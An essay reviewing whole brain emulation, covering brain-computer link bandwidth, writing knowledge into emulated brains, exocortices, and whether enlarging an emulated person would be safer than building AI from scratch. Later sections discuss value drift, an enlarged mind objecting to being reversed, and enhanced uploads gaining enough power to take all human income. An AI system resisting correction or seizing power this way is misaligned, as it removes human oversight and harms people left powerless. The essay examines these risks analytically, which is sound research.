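The figure depends on what one counts. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives speech a rate of 39 bits a second by its sounds but only 13 by its words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025),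 but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts a description of the body's posture alone at about 465 bits a second. (His company makes implants.)

These criticisms matter for controlling a robot body, where posture is important, but less for looking up facts, since even 50 bits a second is very slow for software. A better objection is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, doubts that the brain produces plans much faster than the body can carry them out, but accepts that nobody has measured whether it does.

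Shulman (2023) made a similar point about implants for living people in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*. He was answering *We have to Upgrade*, which urged work on brain implants so that humans could keep up with advanced AI. He thought the bottleneck was "human thinking speeds, not communication bandwidth", and that an AI trying to help would understand ordinary speech perfectly well.

### Timing one database query

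Suppose an emulated engineer needs the melting point of an alloy. She types an eight-word question at two words a second and reads a 20-word answer at four words a second, which is close to the average reading speed. The other times in the table are guesses. The last column assumes a very good link.

| Step | Screen and keyboard | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to ask | 2 s | 2 s |
| Send the question | 4 s | 0.1 s |
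| Search the database | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Take in the answer | 5 s | 1 s |
| Check the answer and apply it | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 16.1 s | 8.2 s |

The link doubles the speed of the query. Even if sending the request and taking in the result were instant, the query would still take about seven seconds, because she would have to decide what to ask for and judge the result.

Even a doubling is probably too optimistic. The question contains 40 bits by Zheng and Meister's count. If she can form the words at only 10 bits a second, the question takes four seconds with or without the link. The answer contains 100 bits, which take 2.2 seconds at 45 bits a second, the fastest reading rate in their table. The total is then 13.3 seconds, so the link makes her only 1.2 times as fast.

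Running her whole brain at five times natural speed would help much more. With an ordinary simulated screen, the query would take about 3.3 seconds of outside time. At a thousand times natural speed, the search would become the main delay, since its 0.05 seconds would feel to her like 50 seconds. A link to her neurons would not shorten the search, but a local copy of the database might.

The example assumes that she knows what to ask. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an economist who could use a result from physics but doesn't know it exists. If his brain had direct access to a physicist's knowledge, the connection might occur to him. This possibility seems to merit more attention than faster typing, though software could provide part of the benefit by following his work and showing suggestions on the screen.

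A direct connection would also be valuable if it could deliver knowledge without reading. English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, which would take about 40 years to read at four words a second without sleep. A computer can copy the text in minutes because it stores files, but an emulated brain's own memory does not work that way.

### What implants can read

Implants for paralysed people show how well software can interpret a brain's output. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) put 256 electrodes into the speech cortex of a man with motor neurone disease. The system got 97.5% of his intended words right, and he held conversations at about 32 words a minute. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues (2025) reached 47.5 words a minute, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, for a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. Justin Jude and colleagues (2025) decoded attempted finger movements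 on an imaginary keyboard, which let one participant type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong.

These systems all restore a lost ability and are slower than a healthy person talking or typing. An emulation's software could record every neuron instead of a few hundred sites, so it should make fewer errors. It would also be faster, up to the rate at which the person forms words.

A system that reads everything would also pick up the many thoughts people don't mean to say. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined speaking, with up to 74% of words right. The system also picked up numbers when the volunteers silently counted shapes. The team could keep the decoder locked until a volunteer imagined a chosen phrase. Jiang argues that a decoded thought becomes communication only when the person selects and confirms it. An emulation that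 could delete files by thought would badly need such a step, even though confirming takes time.

### Why a brain has no place for a file

Sending knowledge into a brain is harder than reading words out of it. A file that says Canberra is the capital of Australia consists of the same bytes on any computer, but in a brain the same fact depends on connections among neurons whose roles developed through one person's experience.

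Suppose that a region has a million neurons, and that each brain represents a concept by making 10,000 of them fire. If two brains have settled on their sets independently, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{10{,}000^2}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100 \text{ neurons}$$

or 1% of the pattern. Two unrelated concepts in the same brain would overlap just as much, so one person's pattern for Canberra would mean nothing in particular to another person.

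An engineer could build a dictionary of neural activity patterns by recording an emulation while it thought about thousands of familiar things. Software could then activate the pattern for Canberra and make the emulated person think of the city. But this would not teach the person that Canberra is Australia's capital. Someone who knows that fact can answer a quiz question, plan a visit to parliament and notice a mistake in a newspaper, and each of these abilities relies on different connections. To add the knowledge directly, an engineer would have to change the right synapses, which the emulation file does not identify.

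Simple associations are easier to add. In 2019 Gisella Vetere, Paul Frankland and colleagues gave mice a memory of something that had never happened. They used light to activate the nerve endings that respond to a particular smell, and at the same time activated a pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real smell. The experimenters relied on the brain's own learning rules to store the association. They knew where to aim the light because those nerve endings gather at a predictable spot in every mouse, but there is no such spot for a fact about Canberra.

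A dictionary would also go out of date, because the brain's patterns drift. Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in the smell cortex of mice. A program trained to identify smells from the neurons' activity on the first day did little better than chance after 32 days. Smelling an odour daily slowed the drift, so a link in constant use might stay readable for longer. Software could also keep relearning an emulation's patterns, since it would have access to every neuron. Freezing the synapses might stop the drift, but then the person could not learn.

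Translation between brains may become easier. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports Patrick Mineault's view that researchers are making progress in aligning recordings from different animals. Such alignment could give an engineer a first guess at a new person's dictionary, which the engineer would then correct using that person's own recordings.

Copies of one person would have much less trouble sharing memories and skills. Two copies that separated a few hours ago would still use the same neurons for nearly everything, so one might be able to receive a memory that the other has formed since. Sotala imagined digital minds sharing self-contained skill modules, which would probably work best among recent copies. This might even work for physical skills. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill fits one pair of hands, but copies could have identical virtual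 hands.

### A new sense

The connection that requires the least engineering is a new stream of input that the brain learns to interpret for itself. Sotala and Valpola mention devices that turn a camera image into tingling on the tongue, which users may come to experience as something like sight. When the US regulator approved one such device in 2015, it reported that 69% of the 74 people who completed a year's training passed an object recognition test. Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis (2013) connected an infrared detector to the whisker cortex of adult rats. After about four weeks the rats could find infrared light, and neurons in that area still responded to whiskers.

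Sending a signal in at an early stage of processing helps, because the brain can then do more of the translation itself. Rao reports that, according to E. J. Chichilnisky, retinal implants have worked poorly because the retina has many cell types that carry different signals, and existing implants do not reproduce that code. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that everyone with a retinal implant remained legally blind. A newer implant stimulates an earlier layer and leaves more of the processing to the surviving retina. Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) found that it significantly improved vision in 26 of the 32 patients they tested after a year.

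A new sense would suit quantities that change continuously, such as the direction of north or the load on a power grid. For text, it would be another way of reading, and there is no obvious reason it would be faster than reading by eye.

### A link to the hippocampus

The hippocampus stores new events quickly, so it is a natural target for an external memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They modelled how activity in one part of it led to activity in a second part when a patient successfully memorised an image. Then they stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient studied new images. Memory improved by 37% over short delays and by 35% in a later recognition test.

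The stimulation used each patient's own code, so nobody had to translate anything. It helped patients store what they were already looking at but added no new information.

Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools, in 14 patients. Performance changed significantly in 22% of patient-category combinations, and improvements were about twice as common as losses. Nearly all the improvement came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. These results are encouraging for treatment but provide little evidence about enhancing a healthy memory.

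An emulation could use a hippocampal link as a diary. Software would save the complete pattern of activity at an important moment, in the person's own neural code, and reinstate it years later as a reminder. But that code drifts over time, and nobody knows whether a pattern from ten years ago would bring back the event or just cause confusion. Software could conceivably also feed in outside facts as if they were experiences, but a large number of them could interfere with real memories.

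### An exocortex

Sotala and Valpola's exocortex is an added region that grows together with the cortex. They describe neighbouring areas of cortex as influencing one another's interpretation of events, with the best-supported interpretation winning. An exocortex would take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for it and the cortex to influence each other. The brain's two hemispheres share 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to need at least millions. Implanting that many electrodes in a biological brain would be very difficult, but in an emulation each connection is an entry in a table.

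The brain and the exocortex would each have to learn what the other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days, and more likely months or years. The exocortex could then act as a permanent translator. Its inner side would adapt as the brain's patterns drift, while its outer side would use a standard format that any database or other exocortex could read. Sotala and Valpola compare this format to a language, which takes a long time to learn but then lets people talk to strangers.

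They also thought in 2012 that scientists already understood the cortex fairly well. That looks optimistic, because the update rules are still missing. But emulating a person who can learn requires those rules, so engineers would have them by the time there was an emulation to extend.

| Connection | Best suited to | Nearest evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sense | Steady signals | Tongue displays in people, infrared in rats | No faster than reading for text |
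| Hippocampal link | The person's own experiences | Stimulation in epilepsy patients | Drift, interference |
| Exocortex | Knowledge the person would not think to look up | Theory, and links between natural areas | Long training, dependence |

The simulated screen would give most of the benefit for most lookups, perhaps with software that predicted the query from neural activity. The exocortex has the greatest potential benefit but would be the hardest to remove, because it is designed to gradually take over some of the brain's work.

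### What evolution could not have tried

As with speed, the evolutionary optimality challenge gives no reason to expect the link itself to cause harm, because no mutation could have connected a brain to a database.

However, some settings that a link would use did evolve, and the challenge applies to them. One is how strongly remembered or imagined material competes with the senses. If an engineer gave the exocortex too much influence, the person might see what the database contained instead of what was in front of them. Another is how readily the hippocampus stores an event. Mutations could have altered this, and stimulation mostly helped damaged memories, as one would expect if healthy ones were already near their best.

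People have used external memory since the invention of writing, so there is direct evidence about its costs.

### Weaker unaided memory

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had volunteers type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. A different experiment in the same paper failed to replicate in 2018. Dana Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) reproduced the effect of saving, but only when people thought the computer would save reliably. A good neural link would be very reliable, so its users might remember little of what they save.

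Relying on external memory is partly a sensible way to save mental effort. Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words were better at remembering the next. It becomes a problem when the external memory is unavailable, or when someone needs to have several facts in mind already to notice how they fit together.

Longer use of the link might weaken the ability itself. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) retested 13 drivers after three years and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation had lost more of their spatial memory. The study was small and did not control who used navigation, so it is weak evidence at best. Emulations would allow a controlled experiment in which some copies used the link for a year, others did not, and all took the same memory tests with the link switched off.

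### Mistaking retrieved text for one's own thought

People already confuse what they know with what they can look up. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated their understanding of unrelated topics more highly. Evan Risko and colleagues (2019) let volunteers save lists of words in a file, then secretly added a word. The volunteers rarely noticed, and often remembered the added word as one they had seen.

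Software can also shift its users' judgements. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The essays written with the assistant leaned towards its side, and so did the opinions those writers gave afterwards. Most did not notice the assistant's bias.

In all these experiments, people could see that the text was on a screen, but an exocortex would remove that clue. Sotala and Valpola expect that having one do part of your thinking "would not feel like anything in particular", because people are not aware of where in the brain their thoughts arise. They present this as a sign that the exocortex would fit in well. It also means that anyone who could edit the database could change what the person seemed to remember, and the person would not sense that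 the information came from outside.

An engineer could make every retrieved item arrive in a distinctive inner voice. That would help the person recognize its source at the time, but people often remember a claim after forgetting where they heard it. A log of everything the link delivered would be more dependable, since the person could check a doubtful memory against it. The engineer could also plant harmless errors in the databases of test copies and count how many errors the copies caught, first with the link and then with an ordinary screen. If they caught far fewer through the link, saving a few seconds per query would not justify using it.

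## Whether scaling up a human brain would be comparatively safe

A botched enhancement could give an emulated person seizures or erase their memories. But many people who want to enlarge emulated brains worry more about AI. They expect somebody to build a mind far more capable than any human's, and they would rather it began as a person than as an AI designed from scratch. "Safe" in this argument means safer than that kind of AI, so a plan could be safe in this sense and still be a bad idea.

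### Why a person might be a better starting point

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the boldest version of the claim. It says that creating any superhuman mind that works much as a human brain does, including an emulation with extra neurons, "solves the alignment problem and the control problem by avoiding them entirely". (The alignment problem is how to give an AI good aims, and the control problem is how to restrain it if that fails.) Its one condition is that the enhanced human mind must come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

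The post offers little support for this, but a reasonable case can be made for it. An emulated person would already have human motives. A good enough scan would copy guilt, affection and a sense of fairness along with everything else, so nobody would have to work out how to program them. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that anyone trying to emulate a person would first produce partial emulations that AI developers could exploit. But its author agrees in the comments that people can expect human successors to share their values because those successors are human, and that giving good values to a newly designed mind is a different challenge. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant suggests that an upload might come with a better guarantee of good aims than a language model. Another adds that when human minds go wrong, they usually do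 so in familiar ways, so people know what to look for.

Evolution has also enlarged brains without redesigning them. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and the human cortex still resembles that of a primate with an unusually large number of neurons. This suggests that a bigger brain could work, but it is weaker evidence about how its owner would behave. One commenter on the essay thinks even a superintelligence grown from an emulated chimpanzee would probably be much better for humans than one grown from a language model. But chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

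Clever or large-brained people don't seem to behave worse than others, which suggests that extra brainpower doesn't make people worse. Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied 21,513 men born in Finland in 1987 and found that recorded crime generally fell as intelligence scores rose. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples and found no consistent link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or manipulativeness. Christina Carlisi and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 672 New Zealanders at age 45 and found that those who had been antisocial since childhood had, on average, a thinner cortex with a smaller surface area.

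Each result has other possible explanations. Clever criminals may get caught less often, and heavy drinking or drug use could thin the cortex of antisocial people. The studies also cover only the normal range of brain sizes and abilities.

Growth could also be gradual, and an engineer could restore an earlier version. A cortex that grows by 1% at a time takes 41 steps to become half as large again, and the person could stop after any of them. But small steps can still add up to a large change. If each version shares 99% of its predecessor's values, and lost values never return, the final version shares

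$$0.99^{41} \approx 66\%$$

of the original's. Each version would seem to the one before it like almost the same person. An engineer should therefore compare every version with an unaltered copy of the original. Reversing the change is harder if the larger version objects, and many people would say that it had a right to refuse.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of the brain that bears on whether a person's motives would stay the same if an engineer enlarged only the cortex. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. The steering part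 is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it contains genetically specified instincts. It controls some behaviour by itself, such as vomiting and goosebumps, and sends the learning part rewards and other training signals.

Byrnes compares this to machine learning, in which one algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on what it is rewarded for. Similarly, a squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social status.

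On this account, kindness depends on social drives in the steering part of the brain, and an engineer could enlarge the cortex without changing them. Byrnes points out that people can be capable without having all the usual social drives. High-functioning sociopaths, for example, understand the world well but seem to lack some of them. A larger cortex therefore need not remove social drives, but it would not supply missing ones, so the choice of whose brain to scan would matter a great deal.

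An essay in Asterisk magazine describes some evidence for the division. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. The essay supports the theory but says its details are far from validated.

Even if Byrnes is right, leaving the steering part alone would not guarantee that a person's values stayed the same. He says that an explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, comes from innate drives and learned knowledge together. Disease provides direct evidence that character also depends on the cortex. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) found that 37% of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the cortex, had begun to commit crimes during their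 illness, compared with 8% of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Losing cortex is very different from gaining it, but these patients' conduct changed without anyone deliberately altering their drives.

The learning part may also influence the rewards. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, so it needs a signal from elsewhere to trigger shame at the right time. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning part, called Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Each one starts with inputs from many neurons, keeps those that help it predict, and weakens the rest. Eventually the thought of a respected colleague can trigger an instinctive reaction such as shame.

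Young songbirds seem to do something similar. They memorise an adult's song, and their dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note they sing matches it, so a learned memory helps determine the reward. If human rewards work like this, enlarging the cortex would change the inputs to the Thought Assessors and could gradually change what the person finds rewarding.

### Drives made for an ordinary mind

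Natural selection tuned human drives in brains of roughly normal size. People of ordinary intelligence already use artificial sweeteners, contraception and drugs to satisfy those drives in ways that defeat their original purpose, and a more capable mind might find many more such ways.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one possible course of action in 10,000 satisfies a drive completely and does the person serious harm. Someone who considers $n$ possibilities will come across at least one of these with probability

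$$1 - 0.9999^{\,n}$$

which is 1% for 100 possibilities and 63% for 10,000. A mind that searched more widely could go wrong in new ways with exactly the same drives.

However, people can find a harmful option without choosing it. Most people have heard that heroin feels wonderful but avoid it because they care about other things. A more intelligent person might also foresee the harm more clearly.

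The balance between learning and steering has shifted before, too. Byrnes compares the share of brain volume in the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. It is 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. The telencephalon is therefore 3.8 times as large as the rest of the brain in a chimpanzee and 6.7 times as large in a human, so the ratio is about 1.8 times higher in humans. Making a human telencephalon half as large again would raise it to 10, a further factor of 1.5. (The rest of the brain includes the cerebellum, which also learns, so this is only a rough guide to the balance.)

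By this measure, the enlargement is slightly smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. But evolution had millions of years to adjust the drives as the cortex grew, and Byrnes himself says both parts of the brain expanded and became more elaborate in our lineage. An engineer who enlarged only the cortex would skip that adjustment.

Temperament can shift when a brain grows, as it did in the mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B and the guppies bred for larger brains, but neither experiment tested anything like kindness.

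### The 2026 case against enlargement

The 2026 forum post that estimated the cost of running an emulation also argues against enlarging one to produce a trustworthy superintelligence. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in the COMT protein is supposed to affect how people think. If such small changes already alter personality, the post argues, making somebody much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention.

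The drug examples are sound, though the COMT one is weak because studies of the gene have produced conflicting results. But the argument depends on the assumption that a larger gain in ability disturbs the person more. A tenth of a milligram of LSD greatly disturbs the mind for a day without making it more capable. Running a brain five times faster would greatly increase its output without altering its chemistry. The examples are therefore good evidence against careless changes to chemistry, but not against every large gain in ability.

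The forum author also expects the effects of enlarging a brain to be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose developers control its design. Developers can already see far more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and will have spent much more effort testing them. One reply is that engineers could record every neuron in an emulation. But a commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that developers can already see every activation in today's AI systems and still do not understand how those systems think.

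Emulations do have one advantage for testing. Engineers could compare the enlarged mind with its unaltered original, which a newly designed AI lacks, and with what psychologists know about other people. But at the forum author's central estimate of $40,000 an hour per copy, running 100 altered copies for a month would cost about $2.9 billion.

Participants in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discuss whether an upload might be only "humanish", meaning that it looks human but works differently inside. One participant thinks experimenters could find out by checking whether its responses have the same causes as a living brain's. This check would work for a faithful copy but less well for an enlarged one, because no living person would have a comparable brain.

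The forum author's last main objection is that AI will probably be ahead by the time human emulation is possible. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but thinks human emulation is decades away without AGI's help. Even with superhuman AI doing the research, the first human emulation would take at least six months and could easily take more than a year, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and researchers would have to test the method on mice first. Everyone would then have to stop improving their AI systems while somebody enlarged a slower, more expensive emulation. The author thinks this is unlikely without a global moratorium on AI development, and gives about a 1% chance that both emulations prove useful and the world can agree on a moratorium.

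Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, hoping that AI models built from human thought and behaviour would share more human values. He says he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast.

This is a strong reason not to rely on enlarged emulations to make AI safe, but not a reason to think they would be more dangerous than AI. *Biological superintelligence* itself says that the enhanced mind has to come first, and a commenter there says the general view is that uploading will not.

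### Whether the parts stay in proportion

The optimists cite large-brained people and our ancestors, whose brains grew as a whole over a lifetime or over many generations. The forum author cites drugs and a gene variant, which alter only one part of the brain's chemistry. Both could be right, because enlarging a brain might be fairly safe if its parts stay in proportion but risky if only one part changes.

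Running the whole brain faster preserves all its internal proportions. Duplicating cortical circuits together with their inhibitory neurons, and halving the connections, initially preserves most of them, although the cortex becomes larger relative to the drives and the duplicates later diverge. Strengthening dopamine bursts without changing the dips alters a single proportion, and the person would start to overvalue gambles.

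Whether a change keeps the brain's parts in proportion is only a rough guide to its safety. Most of the mice whose memory improved after a single gene was altered had no reported drawback, although few experimenters looked hard for one. The size and duration of a change also matter. Dopamine levels in the prefrontal cortex rise and fall all day, so a brief adjustment within their usual range should be fairly safe even though it changes only one part of the brain.

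On this basis, the table ranks the main routes from least to most exposed to side effects. The ranking rests on argument because nobody has tried any of these changes on an emulated person.

| Rank | Route | What moves out of proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running the whole brain faster | The mind's pace compared with the world's |
| 2 | Using software through a simulated screen | Nothing at first, then reliance on unaided memory |
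| 3 | Tuning dopamine or noradrenaline briefly in one region | One region's responses, within their usual range |
| 4 | Duplicating cortical circuits with halved connections | The size of the cortex compared with the drives |
| 5 | Raising working memory capacity | The number of items compared with the control over them |
| 6 | Attaching untrained cortex or an exocortex | A new part that did not develop with the others |
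| 7 | Raising plasticity throughout the brain for a long time | New learning compared with everything already learned |
| 8 | Permanently altering reward signals | What the person wants |

The ranking is least certain in the middle of the table. Duplicating circuits could belong below working memory if the drives depend closely on the size of the cortex. Altered reward signals come last partly because the person may stop wanting to undo the change. The order would also change with the size of the edit, since a 1% rise in plasticity for an hour is surely safer than doubling the cortex.

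### Sane minds that are still dangerous

The table covers risks to the enhanced person, who could remain sane and still be dangerous to others. Speed ranks as the safest route, but Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* names fast hardware and copying as two things that could make uploads very powerful. The article argues that such uploads should be able to take all the income of biological humans, who would then go extinct unless the uploads chose to support them. This could happen even if the uploads' minds had not changed.

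The forum author likewise doubts that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. A commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies the point to enhancement, arguing that humans don't fully share one another's interests and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their less powerful members well.

Ordinary people have practical reasons to behave well that a vastly enhanced person might lack. Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2019) found that groups of more intelligent people cooperated more in repeated games, where cooperation benefits the players in the long run. But an emulation far ahead of everyone else might gain little from cooperating with them. One precaution would be to enhance several people with different views at the same rate, so that none got far ahead of the others. That would multiply the cost, and the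 group could still act together against everyone else.

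## When an enhanced emulation becomes neuromorphic AI

People hope that an enlarged emulation would behave well because it began as a person. That reason becomes weaker as engineers replace more of the person. At some point the program stops being an altered human and becomes neuromorphic AI, an artificial system that uses principles or parts copied from brains without being a copy of anyone.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes human-based AI, which includes emulations and enhanced people, from AI that people design in some other way. He expects human-based systems to share the basic values of the humans they came from, but less basic values might change. For instance, the ordinary wish to survive could lead emulations to care more about other emulations than about biological people. However, a human-based system's motives depend on what remains of the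 human in it, not just on its origin.

### From a copied person to borrowed principles

| System | What comes from the person | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | Wiring, memories, drives | General rules for neurons and synapses |
| Faster copy | The same | The same rules, on faster hardware |
| Enlarged copy | The original circuits | Whatever the new tissue learns |
| Copy with replaced modules | Everything outside the modules | The engineers' designs |
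| Copy compressed into an ordinary neural network | Habits of speech and action | The network's structure and way of learning |
| Generic brain model | Nothing | Typical wiring and cell types |
| AI that borrows principles | Nothing | One or two ideas about brains |

The systems on the list differ both in how much of a particular individual they keep and in how much of the brain they keep. A compressed copy keeps something of the person but nothing of the brain, while a generic model, such as the mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, keeps something of the brain but nothing of a particular individual. At the far end of the list are convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for the same small patterns all over a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima took that idea around 1980 from Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, but nobody expects these networks to have a cat's motives.

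### Compressing a person into a network

Emulations would cost so much to run that somebody would soon try to shrink one. The obvious method is distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described for artificial networks in 2015. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the responses of a larger one, the teacher, across many inputs. If the teacher were an emulated person, the student could be an ordinary artificial network with no simulated dopamine or spikes.

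The reduction in computation might be large. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that $10^{15}$ calculations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain can do. The 2026 forum post on the cost of emulation estimates that an efficient emulation would need 300 to 1,000 times as many. But Carlsmith's figure is for matching the brain's abilities, and a system could match those without resembling any particular person.

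The quality of the match depends on what the student learns from. If it has only the person's words and actions, it gets about 10 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. A year of 16-hour days then provides

$$10 \times 57{,}600 \times 365 \approx 210 \text{ million bits}$$

or 26 megabytes, to represent someone with 100 trillion synapses. At $8,000 per subjective hour, running the teacher for that year would cost about $70 million. Recordings of every simulated neuron would provide far more data, and engineers could then train a replacement for each brain region separately, if the brain divides neatly enough.

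The forum author guesses that distillation could capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little computation, but is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs develop over years. To show a student how a person changes in ten years, the teacher would have to live through ten years, probably many times over. The student would also need a way to learn from its own later experience. If it used the method that trains ordinary networks, it would start as an imitation of the person but change over time the way a machine does.

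### One case and four standards

The McGovern Institute's article reports that scientists have no consensus on what makes even an unenhanced copy "good enough," and it warns that people could sacrifice their health for a digital model that is not really them. An enhanced copy is harder to judge because it should differ from the original in some ways.

Suppose engineers double an emulated historian's cortex by duplicating its neurons and halving their connections. They also give her a software memory that saves everything she reads and retrieves it when she needs it.

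One standard is how much of the original structure remains, but the answer depends on what one counts. The engineers removed nothing, so all 86 billion of her original neurons are still there, and they make up 84% of the enlarged brain's 102 billion. But half of the cortical neurons are duplicates, and so are three-quarters of the synapses between cortical neurons, because each old connection has become four. The engineers also halved the strength of the old synapses, so hardly any connection within the cortex is unchanged.

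Counting also treats every part alike. The hypothalamus takes up well under 1% of the brain, but if Byrnes is right about where drives come from, replacing it would change her motives far more than replacing her whole visual cortex.

Continuity of memory and motives seems closer to what people care about. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct links, such as remembering an event or keeping an intention, from overlapping chains of such links. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but a chain of memories still connects her to that child. If a chain is enough, the historian could pass at every step and still end up with no human motives. Requiring many direct links is stricter, but some people who live long, ordinary lives would fail. Direct links matter more for predicting how the historian will treat others, since a chain shows only that she changed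 gradually.

Behaviour is easier to measure. The doubled cortex passes at first, because duplication leaves its output unchanged. The software memory fails within seconds if someone asks her for a figure from a census she once skimmed. Over years, even two identical copies would grow apart, because different things would happen to them. A fair test therefore compares enhanced copies with unaltered ones. Let $d_0$ be the average difference between two unaltered copies on some measure after ten years, and $d_1$ the average difference between an enhanced copy and an unaltered one. If

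$$\frac{d_1}{d_0} \approx 1$$

the enhancement has changed her no more than chance and circumstances would. Engineers would want a high ratio for her knowledge of history and a ratio near 1 for her honesty.

They could also ask whether she approves. Before the change she can judge only a forecast, and afterwards the enhancement may have influenced her answer. If the enhanced historian no longer enjoys novels, the original may be horrified even though the enhanced one doesn't miss them. Approval is also a poor test of whether she stays human, since she might happily agree to be replaced by an AI that shares nothing with her, as long as it finished her book.

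| Standard | On the first day | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of structure kept | Between almost none and all | Still depends on what one counts |
| Memory and motives | Passes | Passes by a chain, may fail on direct links |
| Behaviour over seconds | Fails if the software memory is on | Probably fails |
| Behaviour over years | Unknown | Depends on the trait |
| Her approval | Based on a forecast | The original and the enhanced copy may disagree |

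Anyone relying on the enhanced emulation's human motives should give most weight to the long comparison with unaltered copies, although it is also the slowest and most expensive test.

### Better copies are not cleverer

Chalmers gives a reason to expect engineers to move further from the original person. He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because a better learning algorithm makes a better learner. Ordinary reproduction does not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation is not obviously extendible either. Making an already accurate copy more accurate brings it closer to the original without making it more intelligent, so a perfect emulation of a mediocre chess player would still play mediocre chess.

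Emulation needs to be combined with another method to get beyond human-level intelligence. Running an emulation faster doesn't count, because Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence. He suggests that people might modify emulated brains, or use them to learn how brains work.

Modifying emulations would not always take much understanding. Shulman's plan to alter thousands of copies and keep the best is close to artificial evolution, which Chalmers counts as extendible, and it might find improvements that nobody could explain. But the trials would be expensive, and there are far too many combinations of changes to try them all. Going far beyond the human level would probably require a theory of how the brain learns and reasons.

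Someone with that theory could take an untrained cortex of any size, instead of starting from a person, and decide what it should find rewarding. Byrnes worries about experiments in which the cortex has ten times as many neurons and the only drive is to maximise a company's share price. Schons, who favours emulation research, sees the spread of such knowledge as one of its main benefits. He compares emulations to the laboratory tools that let chemists borrow drugs from nature, and hopes they will reveal computational methods that people can use elsewhere.

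Chalmers also considers the objection that the human mind may be at a local peak. He replies that designers need not proceed by small improvements, because they can identify a promising design that is quite different and move directly to it. That might well produce greater intelligence, but a mind changed that much would keep little of the original person.

The forum post *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* hypothesizes that human emulations will be largely neuromorphic anyway and that something more productive will appear almost as soon as they do. It offers little evidence, but the problem of extendibility makes the hypothesis plausible.

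### Gaps filled by machine learning

An emulation might contain non-human parts before anyone tried to enhance it. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording single cells throughout a human brain will probably never be possible. If engineers did not know how some part of the brain worked, they could train an artificial network to do its job and use that in its place.

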